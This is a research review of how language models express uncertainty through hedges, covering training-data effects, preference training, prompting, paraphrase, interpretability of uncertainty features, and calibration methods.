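Overall, 35% of the summaries contained no hedges, twice the share for full traces. Pandey and colleagues attribute this to compression, which is plausible, but the summaries and full traces came from different models. Summarising the full traces of an open-weight model and counting hedges in both versions would isolate the effect of compression.

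Gemini 2.5 Flash is the exception, but it had only seven hedge-free traces. That is too few to estimate their accuracy precisely, and the 95% confidence interval runs from 25% to 84%. Pandey and colleagues attribute the exception to Gemini's sparse summaries, which yielded few candidate phrases. But a short hedge list should produce more hedge-free traces, and Gemini had almost none. Its cut-off for hedges was the lowest of the seven models, so its list may have included common phrases that don't express doubt.

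The case for counting hedges is also weaker on summaries, where the ratio's average AUROC was 0.729, almost the same as the 0.726 for trace length. Using only the ten seed words for each list lowered the ratio's AUROC for Claude on MMLU-Pro from 0.834 to 0.700. A provider can also change the count by writing summaries differently, without changing the model, or by training the model to flag doubt while it reasons. Anyone who relies on hedge-free traces should therefore rebuild the word list and recheck its accuracy after either change.

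## Other causes of hedging and of plain assertion

A model's training, the prompt, the language or the text it is rewriting can change how much it hedges without changing its confidence. A researcher who suspects one of these causes can vary it and measure both the hedging and the model's intrinsic confidence. If only the hedging changes, doubt doesn't explain the change, but if both change, the hedges may still reflect doubt. Most studies of these causes measured only the wording, so they don't show whether the model's confidence changed too.

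### Questions and answers in the training text

Models learn to hedge from people's writing, and people hedge for many reasons. In *Navigating the Grey Area*, Zhou, Jurafsky and Hashimoto (2023) counted four expressions in posts from the question-and-answer network Stack Exchange that are included in the Pile, a large public collection of training text.

| Expressions | Uses per million words in questions | Uses per million words in answers |
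|---|---|---|
| "I'm sure", "It must be" | 280 | 104 |
| "It could be", "Maybe it's" | 222 | 436 |

This looks backwards, since the person answering usually knows more than the person asking. Samples of the posts partly explain it. In 34 of 100 uses of "I'm sure" in questions, the writer admitted ignorance or appealed to the group, as in "I'm sure it's a simple error". In another 22, the writer narrowed down the problem by saying what they had already checked. In 25 of 100 uses of "I think" in answers, the writer was politely giving an instruction or a correction. Someone who writes "I think this should work for you" above a few lines of code may have no doubts about the code.

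In another sample, even "100%" meant that the writer was completely certain in only three of 100 uses. Forty-four of the uses were negated, and half of those expressed uncertainty, as in "I'm not 100% sure".

A model trained on these posts could learn to hedge its answers regardless of how strongly it favours them. Ulmer and colleagues looked for such an influence by comparing the markers in newspapers, books, Reddit comments and other texts with those in the answers of six commercial models. Markers that were common in the texts also tended to be common in the answers, with rank correlations between 0.33 and 0.53. But "may" is common in almost all English, so some correlation would appear even if the models' hedges depended only on their confidence. The researchers also couldn't confirm that the models had been trained on those texts.

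A stronger test would be to train two copies of a small model on texts that differ only in how often the answers contain hedges. If one copy then hedges more on questions that both answer equally consistently, the difference in training text caused the extra hedging.

### Markers placed in the prompt

Zhou and colleagues also tested how markers affect the answer that follows them. For example, they followed a question about the capital of France with "I think it's" and let GPT-3 finish the sentence. They tried 50 such openings on four sets of trivia questions. GPT-3 was right 47% of the time after hedges and 40% after boosters.

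Verbs such as "know" and "realize", which presuppose that the claim is true, accounted for most of the gap in accuracy between hedges and boosters. "We realize it's" led to 14% accuracy on capital cities, while many other openings led to 100%. The gap was smaller for GPT-4 on one of the sets, with 82% accuracy after hedges and 79% after boosters.

When GPT-3 answered correctly, it usually gave the right answer a slightly lower probability after a hedge than after a booster, and it spread the remaining probability more evenly over the alternatives. Greater confidence therefore doesn't explain why the hedges helped. Zhou and colleagues suggest that the model was imitating text in which hedges accompany answers and boosters accompany questions. The Stack Exchange counts fit this explanation, but they cover one network of sites and can't establish the cause.

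The experiment suggests that a hedge can influence which answer a model gives, not just qualify an answer it has already chosen. This can happen because a model writes from left to right, so an opening such as "maybe it's" comes before the answer. Asking for the answer before the marker would remove this influence.

Kissling, Merdjanovska and Akbik (2026), in *Self-Aware Knowledge Probing*, tested newer models with statements that differed only in the answer, such as "Balach Marri died in Afghanistan" and "Balach Marri died in Iran". They used the probabilities each model assigned to the statements to calculate a confidence score for the most probable one. Most models were overconfident. For the instruction-tuned Gemma 3 models with 4 and 12 billion parameters, confidence differed from accuracy by an average of about 27 and 19 percentage points, respectively.

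Inserting "possibly" before the verb brought confidence closer to accuracy fairly consistently, as expected if the word lowered the models' confidence. Inserting "certainly" also reduced overconfidence in these two Gemma models, although its meaning would suggest the opposite effect. One possible reason is that any extra adverb makes a simple biographical sentence less natural, which could reduce the differences between the answers. Inserting a word unrelated to certainty, as in "Balach Marri later died in Afghanistan", would test this. If "later" had the same effect as "possibly", the models would be responding more to the insertion than to its meaning.

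Percentages had weaker and less consistent effects than adverbs. Kissling and colleagues suggest that phrases such as "I'm 0% confident that" are too rare in training text for models to interpret reliably.

### Human raters and unhedged answers

After a chatbot has learned from text, developers usually train it further on human preferences. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of replies and choose the better one. A second model, the reward model, learns to predict their choices, and the chatbot learns to write replies that the reward model scores highly. If people tend to choose unhedged replies, the chatbot can learn to drop its hedges without becoming more confident.

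In *Relying on the Unreliable*, Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024) put multiple-choice questions to nine GPT, Llama 2 and Claude models that were available in 2023. With an ordinary prompt, only about one reply in twenty contained any marker of certainty or uncertainty. Prompts that asked for explanations or expressions of certainty produced more boosters (20% of replies) than hedges (14%). Answers with boosters were right more often than answers with hedges (53% compared with 32%), but nearly half of the answers with boosters were still wrong.

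The original GPT-3 and a version trained on example instructions used more hedges than boosters, while a version trained with RLHF used more boosters. The chat version of Llama 2 also used more boosters relative to hedges than its base version did. These comparisons suggest that the later training caused the shift, but for Llama 2 the effect of RLHF can't be separated from that of the instruction training that came before it.

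A test of a public reward model from the OpenAssistant project gave more direct evidence. Zhou and colleagues gave it questions about capital cities, with replies built from 30 common phrasings:

| Wording of the reply | Average reward |
|---|---|
| Plain assertion | 4.03 |
| Booster | 0.82 |
| Hedge | −1.86 |

The scores have no natural unit, but their order matters. Plain assertions scored much higher than boosters, so training a chatbot on this reward model would favor "It's Nouakchott" over "I'm certain it's Nouakchott". Zhou and colleagues also found that people rely on the two wordings about equally.

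The human choices used to train the reward model show a much smaller bias. Hedges appeared in 5.02% of the texts that raters rejected and 4.47% of those they chose. Raters therefore chose about 47% of the texts with hedges, where 50% would mean no preference. Boosters were also slightly more common in rejected texts. Preference training can still turn a small bias into a strong one, because it pushes the chatbot towards whichever wording scores higher.

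Raters may also have rejected hedged texts because the content was worse. In the multiple-choice test, hedged answers were wrong more often, so a rater who preferred correct answers would reject more hedged ones. A fair comparison needs two replies with the same content, one hedged and one not. The capital-city test of the reward model comes closer to this than the raters' choices do.

Ulmer and colleagues describe later research by Leng and others (2025), who found that a reward model and a chatbot trained directly on preferences both leaned towards high certainty. But they also cite Tian and others (2023), who found that after RLHF, models' token probabilities matched accuracy less well, while the percentages they stated matched it better.

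The example replies used in instruction training could have a similar effect. Ulmer and colleagues counted markers in 10,000 examples from each of four public collections and found more strengtheners than weakeners in three of them. However, their list counts "likely" as a strengthener, and words they considered neutral or ambiguous were the largest group in three of the collections.

Models no longer avoid hedges as they did in 2023. The five that Sadi and colleagues tested hedged about 17% of their answers unprompted, although the questions and prompts differed from those in the earlier tests. To measure how preference training affects hedging in a current open-weight model, a researcher could give its base and final versions the same questions and compare how often they hedge answers with the same intrinsic confidence. Without that matching, one version might hedge less because its answers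 had become more consistent, which would justify less hedging.

### Instructions, roles and languages

A user can change how much a model hedges by asking for a different kind of answer. *Demands Are All You Need* (2026), a student's first paper, tested GPT-4o mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash on 50 opinion questions and 50 factual ones. Each model answered every question three times, once with the question alone, once with an invitation to share caveats and once with a demand for a straight answer. GPT-4o mini then rated the hedging in all 900 replies from 0 (none) to 4 (excessive).

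| Addition to the question | Opinion questions | Factual questions |
|---|---|---|
| Invitation to share caveats | 2.38 | 0.81 |
| None | 1.59 | 0.07 |
| Demand for a straight answer | 0.43 | 0.00 |

The demand included the words "No maybes, no qualifiers", so the models may have dropped hedges because they were told to, rather than because of the commanding tone. Each model also answered each version only once, and a human rater gave exactly the same score as GPT-4o mini on only 67 of 100 replies.

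The factual questions are more informative than the opinion questions because all three models could almost certainly answer them correctly. Even on questions such as who wrote *Hamlet*, an invitation to share caveats raised the average score from 0.07 to 0.81. Some of the added caveats were accurate and did not reflect doubt. For instance, one reply about water's boiling point at sea level, which is 100°C, included the caveat that the temperature varies with atmospheric pressure.

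On opinion questions, even unprompted hedges don't necessarily express doubt about a fact. "It depends on their goals" is a reasonable answer to a question about the best programming language for beginners. The paper suggests that human raters may have rewarded this kind of caution on contested topics, which would be the opposite of the bias Zhou and colleagues found, but it didn't test this. Answers could be misleading when the models had to drop their qualifications. Claude Haiku 4.5, for example, answered that eating meat is unethical, then added that it had removed the qualifiers on request and that doing so was misleading.

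Giving a model a social role can also make it hedge more, even without an instruction to hedge. People hedge more when they speak to someone of higher status or when being wrong would have serious consequences. Ulmer and colleagues gave six commercial models 250 trivia questions and had them play roles such as an employee trying to impress a boss, a suspect under interrogation or a citizen addressing a monarch. In the neutral setting, most models used only words, only numbers or neither to express uncertainty. In settings with a strict hierarchy, they expressed uncertainty in almost every answer, often with both words and numbers.

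The researchers also checked whether boosters accompanied right answers and hedges accompanied wrong ones. They used a measure called Yule's Y, which in its standard form is

Y = (√(a × d) − √(b × c)) ÷ (√(a × d) + √(b × c)),

where a and b are the numbers of right and wrong answers with boosters, and c and d are the numbers of right and wrong answers with hedges. If a model is right in 90 of 100 answers with boosters and 40 of 80 answers with hedges, Y is (60 − 20) ÷ (60 + 20), or 0.5. A value of 1 means a perfect match, 0 means no relation and −1 means that the markers point the wrong way.

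Y covered almost its entire range across models and roles, although the questions were identical. The extreme values may be less impressive than they look, because a model that uses very few boosters can get a perfect score by luck. Y reaches 1 whenever no wrong answer contains a booster, as long as at least one right answer contains a booster and at least one wrong answer contains a hedge. The experiment also didn't measure intrinsic confidence under each role. Sampling every question repeatedly in each setting would show whether the model playing a suspect only sounds less sure or also answers less consistently.

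Wording also depends on the subject of the question. Ulmer and colleagues found large differences in wording between school and professional subjects. However, some subjects are harder for models than others, so part of these differences could reflect real uncertainty.

Changing the language can change the conventions for hedging, the model's knowledge and the meaning of its words at once. Ulmer and colleagues point out that languages express uncertainty in very different ways and that a model's knowledge and calibration vary between them. Models can also assign different meanings to hedges, as they did when Tang and colleagues switched their prompts from English to Chinese. Translating an English hedge list isn't enough, because a translated word may not always be a hedge. The German word "wohl", for example, can mean "probably" or "well". Very few lists with confidence values exist for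 languages other than English, so a fair comparison needs native speakers to choose and rate the markers. It should also include only questions that the model answers equally consistently in both languages.

### Hedges lost in paraphrase

When a model paraphrases a text, the hedges in the original express its author's uncertainty. A radiologist might write that an enlarged space behind the breastbone is possibly due to chronic lung disease. If the paraphrase says that lung disease caused it, the model has turned the radiologist's guess into a diagnosis. The missing hedge does not indicate how confident the model is in the diagnosis.

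Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From 'May' to 'Is'*, measured how often this happens. They gave five models 397 sentences about scientific findings and 800 from radiology reports. The models had to paraphrase each sentence, rewrite a finding for a newspaper or explain a radiology result to a patient. Another model, GPT-5.4 mini, compared each original with its new version without being told which was which, and judged whether one sounded more certain. The table gives the share of sentences whose certainty changed in either direction:

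| Model | Science, paraphrase | Science, news version | Radiology, paraphrase | Radiology, for patients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 nano | 37.5% | 44.3% | 25.8% | 12.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 48.1% | 74.8% | 29.1% | 20.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 60.2% | 75.3% | 24.3% | 26.8% |
| Qwen3 8B | 43.1% | 57.7% | 31.1% | 18.2% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 64.0% | 69.3% | 38.3% | 26.0% |

Most models strengthened sentences, making them more certain, about 1.5 to 2 times as often as they weakened them. The main exception was Llama 3.3 70B, which weakened radiology sentences more often than it strengthened them. Hedged sentences have more room to become certain, but that doesn't fully explain the difference. On the scientific findings, four of the five models strengthened 50% to 75% of the least certain sentences and weakened only 20% to 50% of the most certain ones.

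These percentages are rough because certainty is hard to judge. The 129 people who rated a sample of the pairs agreed with each other only slightly more than they would by chance. GPT-5.4 mini matched their average judgement better than a typical individual rater did, so it is a reasonable substitute for a human rater, but its ratings are still imprecise.

Newspaper style accounts for part of the change. Claude and Gemini often wrote that scientists had "discovered" something where the original was more cautious. But the same judge found a change in only 23.9% of news versions written by people. This comparison is informal, since the journalists had other goals and more context. Newspaper style also can't explain the changes in ordinary paraphrases.

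Repeated paraphrasing can make the problem worse. Claude Haiku 4.5 had strengthened 20% of the radiology sentences after one paraphrase, and 40% after paraphrasing its own output four more times. On the scientific findings, most of the change happened in the first round. Larger models didn't reliably preserve certainty better. On news versions, Claude Opus 4.7 changed the certainty of 55.7% of sentences, fewer than Haiku, but the full GPT-5.4 changed 46.1%, slightly more than its smallest version.

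Belem and colleagues tried to prevent changes in certainty by telling the model to preserve it, keep the meaning and add nothing unsupported. The share of news versions with changed certainty fell from 64.3% to 41.9%, and the share of paraphrases from 50.6% to 40.1%. Increases no longer clearly outnumbered decreases, so the average certainty was about right, but many individual sentences still had the wrong level of certainty. Checking only the total number of hedges in a set of summaries could miss these errors, because a hedge added to one claim offsets a hedge lost from another, so each claim has to be compared with its source.

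The researchers also tested whether the models were expressing their own opinions. They had each model rate its belief in every scientific claim, then compared the ratings with how the model had changed each claim's certainty. The correlation was about −0.1, so models didn't tend to strengthen the claims they rated higher. This is good evidence that hedges in a paraphrase are a poor guide to the model's confidence, although it relies on the models' stated beliefs. Belem and colleagues mention writing conventions and preference training as possible causes of the changes, but note that the 2024 results on preference training came from question answering and don't establish it as the cause here.

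### Hesitancy as a style

Some phrases sound uncertain without weakening any particular claim. Bakhshi (2026), in *Saying More Than They Know*, calls this "performed hesitancy" and distinguishes two forms. The first is stock phrases about complexity, such as saying a relationship is "deeply nuanced and admits no easy answers". The second mentions a condition or point of view without explaining it, as in "It depends on how one defines causation."

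Bakhshi compared 75 essays by human experts, 75 by other human writers and 75 by four language models, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. The human essays were all written before ChatGPT's release in November 2022, and the models wrote on the same topics as the experts. Another language model labelled the markers in each sentence, counting "might", "perhaps" and phrases such as "judging by the biopsy results" as genuine.

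| Writers | Performed markers per sentence | Genuine markers per sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Human experts | 0.057 | 0.283 |
| Other human writers | 0.058 | 0.182 |
| Language models | 0.114 | 0.242 |

At these rates, an average model essay of about 105 sentences contains 12 performed markers, while an average expert essay of about 93 sentences contains five. Models were also more likely to end without a conclusion, for example by calling the matter an open question. 18 of the 75 model essays ended this way, compared with two essays by experts and six by other writers.

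The prompt may have caused part of the difference, because it included instructions to acknowledge a counterargument and "engage honestly with uncertainty". Bakhshi argues that this probably reduced performed hesitancy. It could just as easily have increased performed hesitancy, since a model told to discuss uncertainty might write that there are no easy answers in order to comply. Generating the essays again without the instruction would show which effect it had. Bakhshi also didn't check the labels against human coders' labels, and deciding whether a phrase is performed or genuine takes more judgement than finding the word "might".

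The result also doesn't show that the models' ordinary hedges are meaningless. "Might" and "perhaps" counted as genuine wherever they expressed possibility, even if the model was fully confident in the claim. Bakhshi's categories depend on the meaning of the text, so they can't show whether a hedge matches the model's intrinsic confidence.

Researchers can identify many hedges that only perform caution by deleting them and checking whether any remaining claim becomes stronger. Deleting "might" from "the tumour might respond to treatment" strengthens the claim, but deleting "this is a deeply nuanced issue" from an essay usually leaves every other claim as strong as before. Phrases like the second belong in a separate count, because they have no specific claim whose confidence a researcher could estimate by sampling.

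## What happens inside the model when it hedges

Researchers who have a copy of a model can examine its internal activity to look for what makes it write "might" instead of "is". They can test whether the choice of word depends on a representation of uncertainty, meaning an internal signal that is stronger when more than one answer is still open. If it does, hedging is not only a habit of style. Answer keys and repeated samples can show only whether hedges accompany errors or inconsistent answers.

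### Directions, features and interventions

A model converts each token into a long list of numbers, called activations, and each layer updates the list. A linear direction is a fixed pattern of change in that list. Suppose the list had only two numbers, averaging (3, 5) before hedged answers and (1, 5) before plain assertions. The difference, (2, 0), would be the direction, and the first number would show how far a new case lies along that direction. Real models use thousands of numbers, and a direction usually involves many of them.

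A transcoder breaks this activity into parts that are easier to interpret. It is a second network, trained to reproduce the output of one part of a layer using a very large set of units, only a few of which are active at a time. These units are called features, and many of them respond to something recognisable. *Understanding, Predicting, and Steering LLM Behavior via Representational Effective Theory* (2026), which used a similar tool on gpt-oss-20b, lists a feature that responds most strongly to "perhaps", "maybe" and similar words.

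A difference in activations doesn't prove that the model uses it. In the stories about hidden objects, the version in which the object could be in either of two boxes also rules out one fewer box in its text, so the activations would differ even in a model with no representation of uncertainty. Researchers therefore keep the prompt the same and change the activations while the model writes, either by adding a multiple of a direction or by multiplying a feature's activity by some factor, where 0 switches it off. If hedges appear or disappear, the direction or feature can influence the wording. Random changes of the same size serve as a control, since almost any disturbance might make a model's answers less definite.

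### A direction for sounding uncertain

Ji, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Calibrating Verbal Uncertainty as a Linear Feature to Reduce Hallucinations*, looked for such a direction in versions of Llama 3.1, Mistral and Qwen2.5 with 7 or 8 billion parameters. They asked each model trivia questions, told it to hedge if it was uncertain, and had a larger model score how uncertain the answers sounded. They then took the questions with the highest and lowest scores and recorded the activations at the last token of each question, before the model had written any of its answer. The direction is

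direction = average activations before uncertain-sounding answers − average activations before certain-sounding answers.

From the middle layers onwards, the two groups of questions separated clearly, and the directions from three sets of trivia questions were very similar. Adding the direction to the activations made answers sound less certain, and subtracting it made them sound more certain. A language model both chose the examples and scored the results, which raised a concern about circularity. The researchers therefore also derived a direction from how similar answers were to stock phrases such as "Your guess is as good as mine", and this direction had the same effect.

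The direction may reflect refusal as much as hedging. The scoring instructions gave refusals the maximum uncertainty score, so the most uncertain examples probably included many questions that the model declined to answer.

Ji and colleagues also compared semantic entropy, calculated from ten sampled answers, with how uncertain the answers sounded. The correlation averaged 0.28 to 0.34 for the three smaller models and 0.60 for Llama 3.1 70B. Refusals lower these figures somewhat artificially. A model that replies "I don't know" every time sounds as uncertain as possible, but its samples all agree, so its semantic entropy is zero. Llama 3.1 8B refused 43% of the questions in PopQA, where the correlation was 0.05, and 5% of those in TriviaQA, where it was 0.59. The two measures seem to carry partly different information, since using both predicted errors better than using either alone in eight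 of nine pairings of model and dataset.

The researchers then used the direction to reduce confident errors. They intervened only on answers that a detector flagged as likely wrong, and made the change larger when the samples disagreed more than the wording suggested. The table shows results as shares of all questions, averaged over the three datasets. The hedged-error column is calculated from the other figures.

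| Model | Confident errors | Hedged errors afterwards | Refusals | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 32.4% → 22.3% | 3.4% | 19.1% → 27.9% | 48.5% → 46.4% |
| Mistral 7B | 46.9% → 29.1% | 6.3% | 7.8% → 21.2% | 45.3% → 43.4% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 48.1% → 34.6% | 8.5% | 16.2% → 22.1% | 35.7% → 34.9% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 29.7% → 23.5% | 3.5% | 6.1% → 10.1% | 64.1% → 62.9% |

Confident errors fell by about 30% on average, but the models also gave one or two fewer correct answers per hundred questions. For Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral, about two-thirds of the reduction in confident errors came from refusals, and the rest came from wrong answers that now included a hedge. For the other two models, hedges accounted for more than half of the reduction.

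The random control weakens the result on one dataset. For Llama 3.1 8B on TriviaQA, the direction cut confident errors by 4.3 percentage points, and random changes of the same strength cut them by 3.2. On the other two datasets, the direction did more than twice as well as random changes. So the direction has an effect of its own, but some of the improvement came from disturbing the model when it was about to make a mistake. The detector and the sampled answers, not the direction, determined which answers needed a hedge.

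### Twenty features that lead to "might"

Mazzaccara and colleagues looked for smaller parts of the mechanism in Qwen3-4B, a model with 4 billion parameters. They turned Li and colleagues' stories into open questions. Each prompt supplied the beginning of the reply, such as "The stamp", and the model wrote the rest. The clues established where the object was in 150 prompts and left at least two possibilities in the other 300.

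Whenever the clues settled the matter, the model answered correctly, always using a plain assertion rather than "must". When they didn't, it still made an unjustified plain assertion in 34 answers, 14% of those counted. The researchers excluded about 60 other answers that listed the possible places or repeated the clues. When the instructions told the model to write "I don't know" if the answer was unclear, it did worse, wrongly committing to an answer in 27% of cases. When it had to rate its confidence from 1 to 5 instead, it gave a 5 in 80% of the cases that should have received a lower rating.

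To find the responsible features, the researchers compared correct answers in the two kinds of story, using layers 20 to 29. They scored each feature in two ways:

- **Selectivity** is how much more active the feature is in one kind of story than in the other.
- **Causal contribution** is how far the feature pushes the next word towards "is" or "did", or towards "might" or "could".

A feature can do well on one score and badly on the other. It might respond to the number of clues without affecting the answer, or push towards "might" in every story. Mazzaccara and colleagues therefore ranked features by both scores and excluded those that were more active in one kind of story but pushed towards the wording of the other. They then multiplied the activity of the top 20 features for uncertainty, or the top 20 for certainty, by different factors:

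| Features | Factor | Answers tested | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty | 1.5 | 34 unjustified plain assertions | 23 became hedged |
| Uncertainty | 2.5 or more | 34 unjustified plain assertions | 32 became hedged |
| Uncertainty | 0.5 | Correctly hedged answers | 39% still correct |
| Uncertainty | 0 | Correctly hedged answers | 0% still correct |
| Certainty | 0 | Correct plain assertions | 100% still correct |
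| Uncertainty | 3 | 82 answers that should have been "I don't know" | 30 became "I don't know" |
| Uncertainty | 3 | 241 unjustified ratings of 5 | 1 fell below 5 |

The suppression results are the strongest evidence. When the researchers switched off the 20 uncertainty features, the model wrote "is" or "did" in all 206 stories where it had previously hedged. When they suppressed random features instead, 99% of the hedged answers stayed correct. The effect also grew steadily as they turned the uncertainty features down, which would be unlikely if they had merely broken the model at some point. In these stories, then, the choice of "might" depends on a small set of features.

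The 32 corrections are limited evidence that boosting the features can cure overconfidence, because Mazzaccara and colleagues boosted them only in stories where they already knew that a hedge was right. A boost that produces "might" everywhere would pass the same test. In a further experiment with questions about everyday and unusual events, boosting the features changed "someone can start a fire" to "someone could start a fire" in a sentence about kindling, adding a hedge where none was needed. Using the features to correct a model would require a separate signal for when to boost them, as in Ji and colleagues' method.

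The features aren't tied to particular English words. Boosting them turned some committed answers into "I don't know", which contains no modal verb, and raised accuracy on the open stories in that setting from 72.7% to 82.7%. It also raised accuracy on stories in Italian, from 43.9% to 57.2%, and in Chinese, from 64.1% to 70.6%. These effects are partial, but features tied only to "might" and "could" would be unlikely to produce them.

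The numeric ratings barely changed. The model gave the rating 5 an average probability of 0.95 in the cases it got wrong, so the boost would have had to overcome a very strong preference for that rating. Larger models can behave differently. Cheng, Sodagar and colleagues (2026), in *On the Interplay between Backtracking and Latent Confidence Directions in Reasoning Models*, derived a direction from the ratings that three 32-billion-parameter models gave their own answers on a scale from 0 to 9. Adding it raised the ratings, made the models less likely to follow an answer with "wait" or "but", and often made the wording more confident. Subtracting it produced doubtful wording, or made the models abandon an answer and start again. Ratings and wording therefore seem to share some internal mechanisms in the larger models, even though Qwen3-4B's features for "might" had almost no effect on its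 ratings.

### Is certainty the default?

Mazzaccara and colleagues conclude that certainty is Qwen3-4B's default and uncertainty an override. On this reading, a broad group of features active in both kinds of story pushes the model towards "is", and a small group of uncertainty features changes the word to "might" when the clues leave the answer open. If the uncertainty features are too weak, the model still outputs "is" and appears overconfident.

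Two results support this reading. Fifteen uncertainty features supplied half of the direct push towards "might" or "could", while the features specific to certainty contributed almost nothing to "is". In the stories where the model was wrongly certain, the uncertainty features accounted for only 17% of the total feature activity, compared with 30% when the model hedged correctly.

Suppressing the certainty features changed nothing, but this is weaker support than it seems. The researchers had already found that these features hardly push towards "is", so little effect could be expected. A more demanding test would be to suppress more and more of the shared features and check whether "might" replaces "is" or the sentence becomes incoherent. The default may also depend on how the reply begins. A form of "to be" is the obvious continuation after "The stamp", but other words would be more likely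 after "Perhaps". Training that rewards assertive answers could also have contributed, although comparisons within a single model can't show this.

*Wired for Overconfidence* (Zhao, He and colleagues, 2026), by contrast, found a compact mechanism that pushes numeric confidence up in two models with 3 billion parameters. The models first answered a factual question and then rated their confidence from 0 to 99. The researchers replaced wrong answers in the prompt with the right ones and traced which parts of the model accounted for the change in its leaning towards high or low ratings. Removing less than 0.6% of the connections between the model's parts eliminated 74% to 79% of the leaning towards high ratings.

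Both findings can be true. Zhao and colleagues examined ratings of factual answers, and selected cases where the model was confident in its wrong answer but less confident when the right answer replaced it. Mazzaccara and colleagues examined the choice of a verb in logic stories. A model could write "is" by default and still have a dedicated mechanism for writing a confidence rating of "95". But the contrast is a good reason not to conclude from one small model's verbs that confidence in general is a default.

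### From hidden objects to remembered facts

In the stories, the uncertainty comes from the prompt, so choosing the right modal there is a different skill from hedging a fact the model recalls only weakly. The 20 features might be used for both, or they might respond only to open possibilities described in the text.

Mazzaccara and colleagues also switched off Qwen3-4B's reasoning mode, and they mention earlier evidence that reasoning and larger size both reduce overconfidence. A model that first writes out the remaining boxes may base its verb on that text, using a different set of features.

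Studies that use factual questions disagree about how closely expressed confidence is linked to knowledge. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) reports one direction in a model's activations that tracks accuracy, with a correlation of 0.80, and another that controls the confidence the model states. The two are nearly at right angles, so moving along one hardly changes the position along the other. Such a model has useful information about its likely errors but mostly fails to express it. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) suggests a closer link. It found that models store a representation of confidence soon after they write an answer, and that this representation explains much of the variation in stated confidence that token probabilities do not explain. This is consistent with models evaluating their answers in some way, rather than only reporting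 how fluently they produced them. But both studies concern confidence that a model states on request, and hedges could behave differently.

In *U-Space*, Braun, Loose and colleagues (2026) identified the internal directions that make a model more likely to produce words expressing uncertainty or certainty, then subtracted the certainty directions from the uncertainty ones. They used the result to measure how strongly three reasoning models, with up to 31 billion parameters, leaned towards doubt when they finished reasoning. Among responses of similar length, this measure alone predicted errors modestly, with an AUROC of 0.66 to 0.68. Pushing the models along the same directions made them hesitate even over simple questions.

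As that last result illustrates, making a model hesitate by adding a direction shows that the direction can cause hesitation, but not that it causes the hesitation users normally see. Cheng and colleagues give the same warning about their own direction. Adding it made all three models more likely to settle on an answer, but in one of them, the direction's natural strength did not correlate with whether the model settled. It did correlate with the probability of a word such as "wait" coming next. *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (2026) notes that the same kind of intervention can work well for one concept, prompt, dataset or layer and poorly for another.

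Researchers could test whether the features for "might" track a model's intrinsic confidence. They could ask Qwen3-4B several thousand trivia questions without mentioning uncertainty, sample each answer twenty times, and record the activity of the 20 features just before each answer. If the features are more active when the samples disagree, and suppressing them removes hedges mainly from those answers, the model's hedges depend at least partly on its intrinsic confidence. If the features are equally active whether the model answers "Saturn" in all twenty samples or only ten, they still produce the word "might", but readers can't use the word to infer how likely the model is to repeat its answer.

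## Making a model's hedges match its confidence

A developer can try to fix a model's hedges without changing what the model knows. The simplest methods change the prompt or rewrite the finished answer, while others retrain the model. The methods also differ in whether they match the hedges to the model's intrinsic confidence or to its accuracy.

### Prompting

Prompting works on any model that follows instructions, including closed ones. Liu, Yona and colleagues (2025), in *MetaFaith*, had GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet write system prompts, the standing instructions that a model receives before the user's question. They compared three strategies:

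- **Reflection.** The prompt asks the model to write intermediate thoughts about its own certainty.
- **Sensitivity.** The prompt describes the model as good at sensing its own uncertainty.
- **Sensitivity with hedges.** The prompt adds examples of uncertain wording to that description.

The "sensitivity with hedges" prompt worked best. On average over ten datasets, from obscure facts to maths, it raised cMFG (the measure of faithful calibration) by up to 0.24 over a simple instruction to hedge, and by up to 0.30 over no instruction. Twelve other strategies, such as worked examples and step-by-step instructions, added at most 0.08 in a smaller test. Models declined about 7% of questions under the simple instruction and 2% under MetaFaith. Their intrinsic confidence stayed about the same under every prompt, so the gain came from the wording of their answers. Human annotators preferred the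 MetaFaith answers to those from the simple instruction in 83% of comparisons.

MetaFaith is meant to match a model's hedges to its intrinsic confidence, and prompts designed to improve factual calibration can make that match worse. One such prompt has the model list facts and reflect on them before answering. It lowered cMFG by up to 0.4, partly because the added explanations made the answers sound more decisive.

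MetaFaith involves no training, so there was no training vocabulary for its judge, Gemini 2.0 Flash, to share. The judge's scores correlated at 0.67 with human ratings of common hedges, which makes them a rough substitute for human readings. The bigger problem is that most models' final scores on PopQA were at most about 0.75, which a model would also get by hedging every answer at 50%.

Liu and Cohan later tested a prompt of this kind on four models and measured how much the markers differed in MIC, the model's average intrinsic confidence when it uses a marker. With the prompt, this variation fell in all four models, from 0.29 to 0.13 for Llama 3.1 8B and from 0.17 to 0.12 for Qwen3 32B. The choice of hedge was therefore a weaker sign of the model's confidence. Liu and Cohan write that such prompts can "somewhat improve" the MIC results, but the error within a dataset also rose slightly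 for every model.

The two studies are compatible if the prompt mainly makes models hedge more often. A model that used to assert everything would then get a higher cMFG, but readers still couldn't tell which of its answers were doubtful.

### Rewriting the finished answer

A separate program can choose the hedge after the model has answered. Yeh and colleagues do this in five steps:

1. Sample 20 answers to the question, group them by meaning, and take one from the largest group.
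2. Estimate confidence in that answer, for example from the share of samples in its group.
3. Correct the estimate, using other answers already marked right or wrong.
4. Find the five hedges on a prepared list that sound closest to the corrected confidence.
5. Have another model, gpt-oss-20b, rewrite the answer to match those hedges.

The correction in the third step is called Platt scaling:

corrected confidence = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−x), where x = w × log(p ÷ (1 − p)) + b.

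Here p is the original estimate, and the program chooses w and b to fit the marked answers. If w is 1 and b is −1.5, a confidence of 0.9 becomes 0.67 and a confidence of 0.7 becomes 0.34. Fitting to marked answers adjusts confidence toward accuracy.

Yeh and colleagues tested five models on MMLU (multiple-choice exam questions), SQuAD 2.0 (questions about a passage) and TruthfulQA (questions about common misconceptions). They fitted the correction on 30% of each dataset and tested it on the rest. The table compares two ways of estimating confidence in the second step: scoring the original wording and comparing repeated samples.

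| Dataset | AUROC before | AUROC after, from wording | AUROC after, from samples | Cut in ECE, from wording | Cut in ECE, from samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 0.51 | 0.53 | 0.64 | 38% | 50% |
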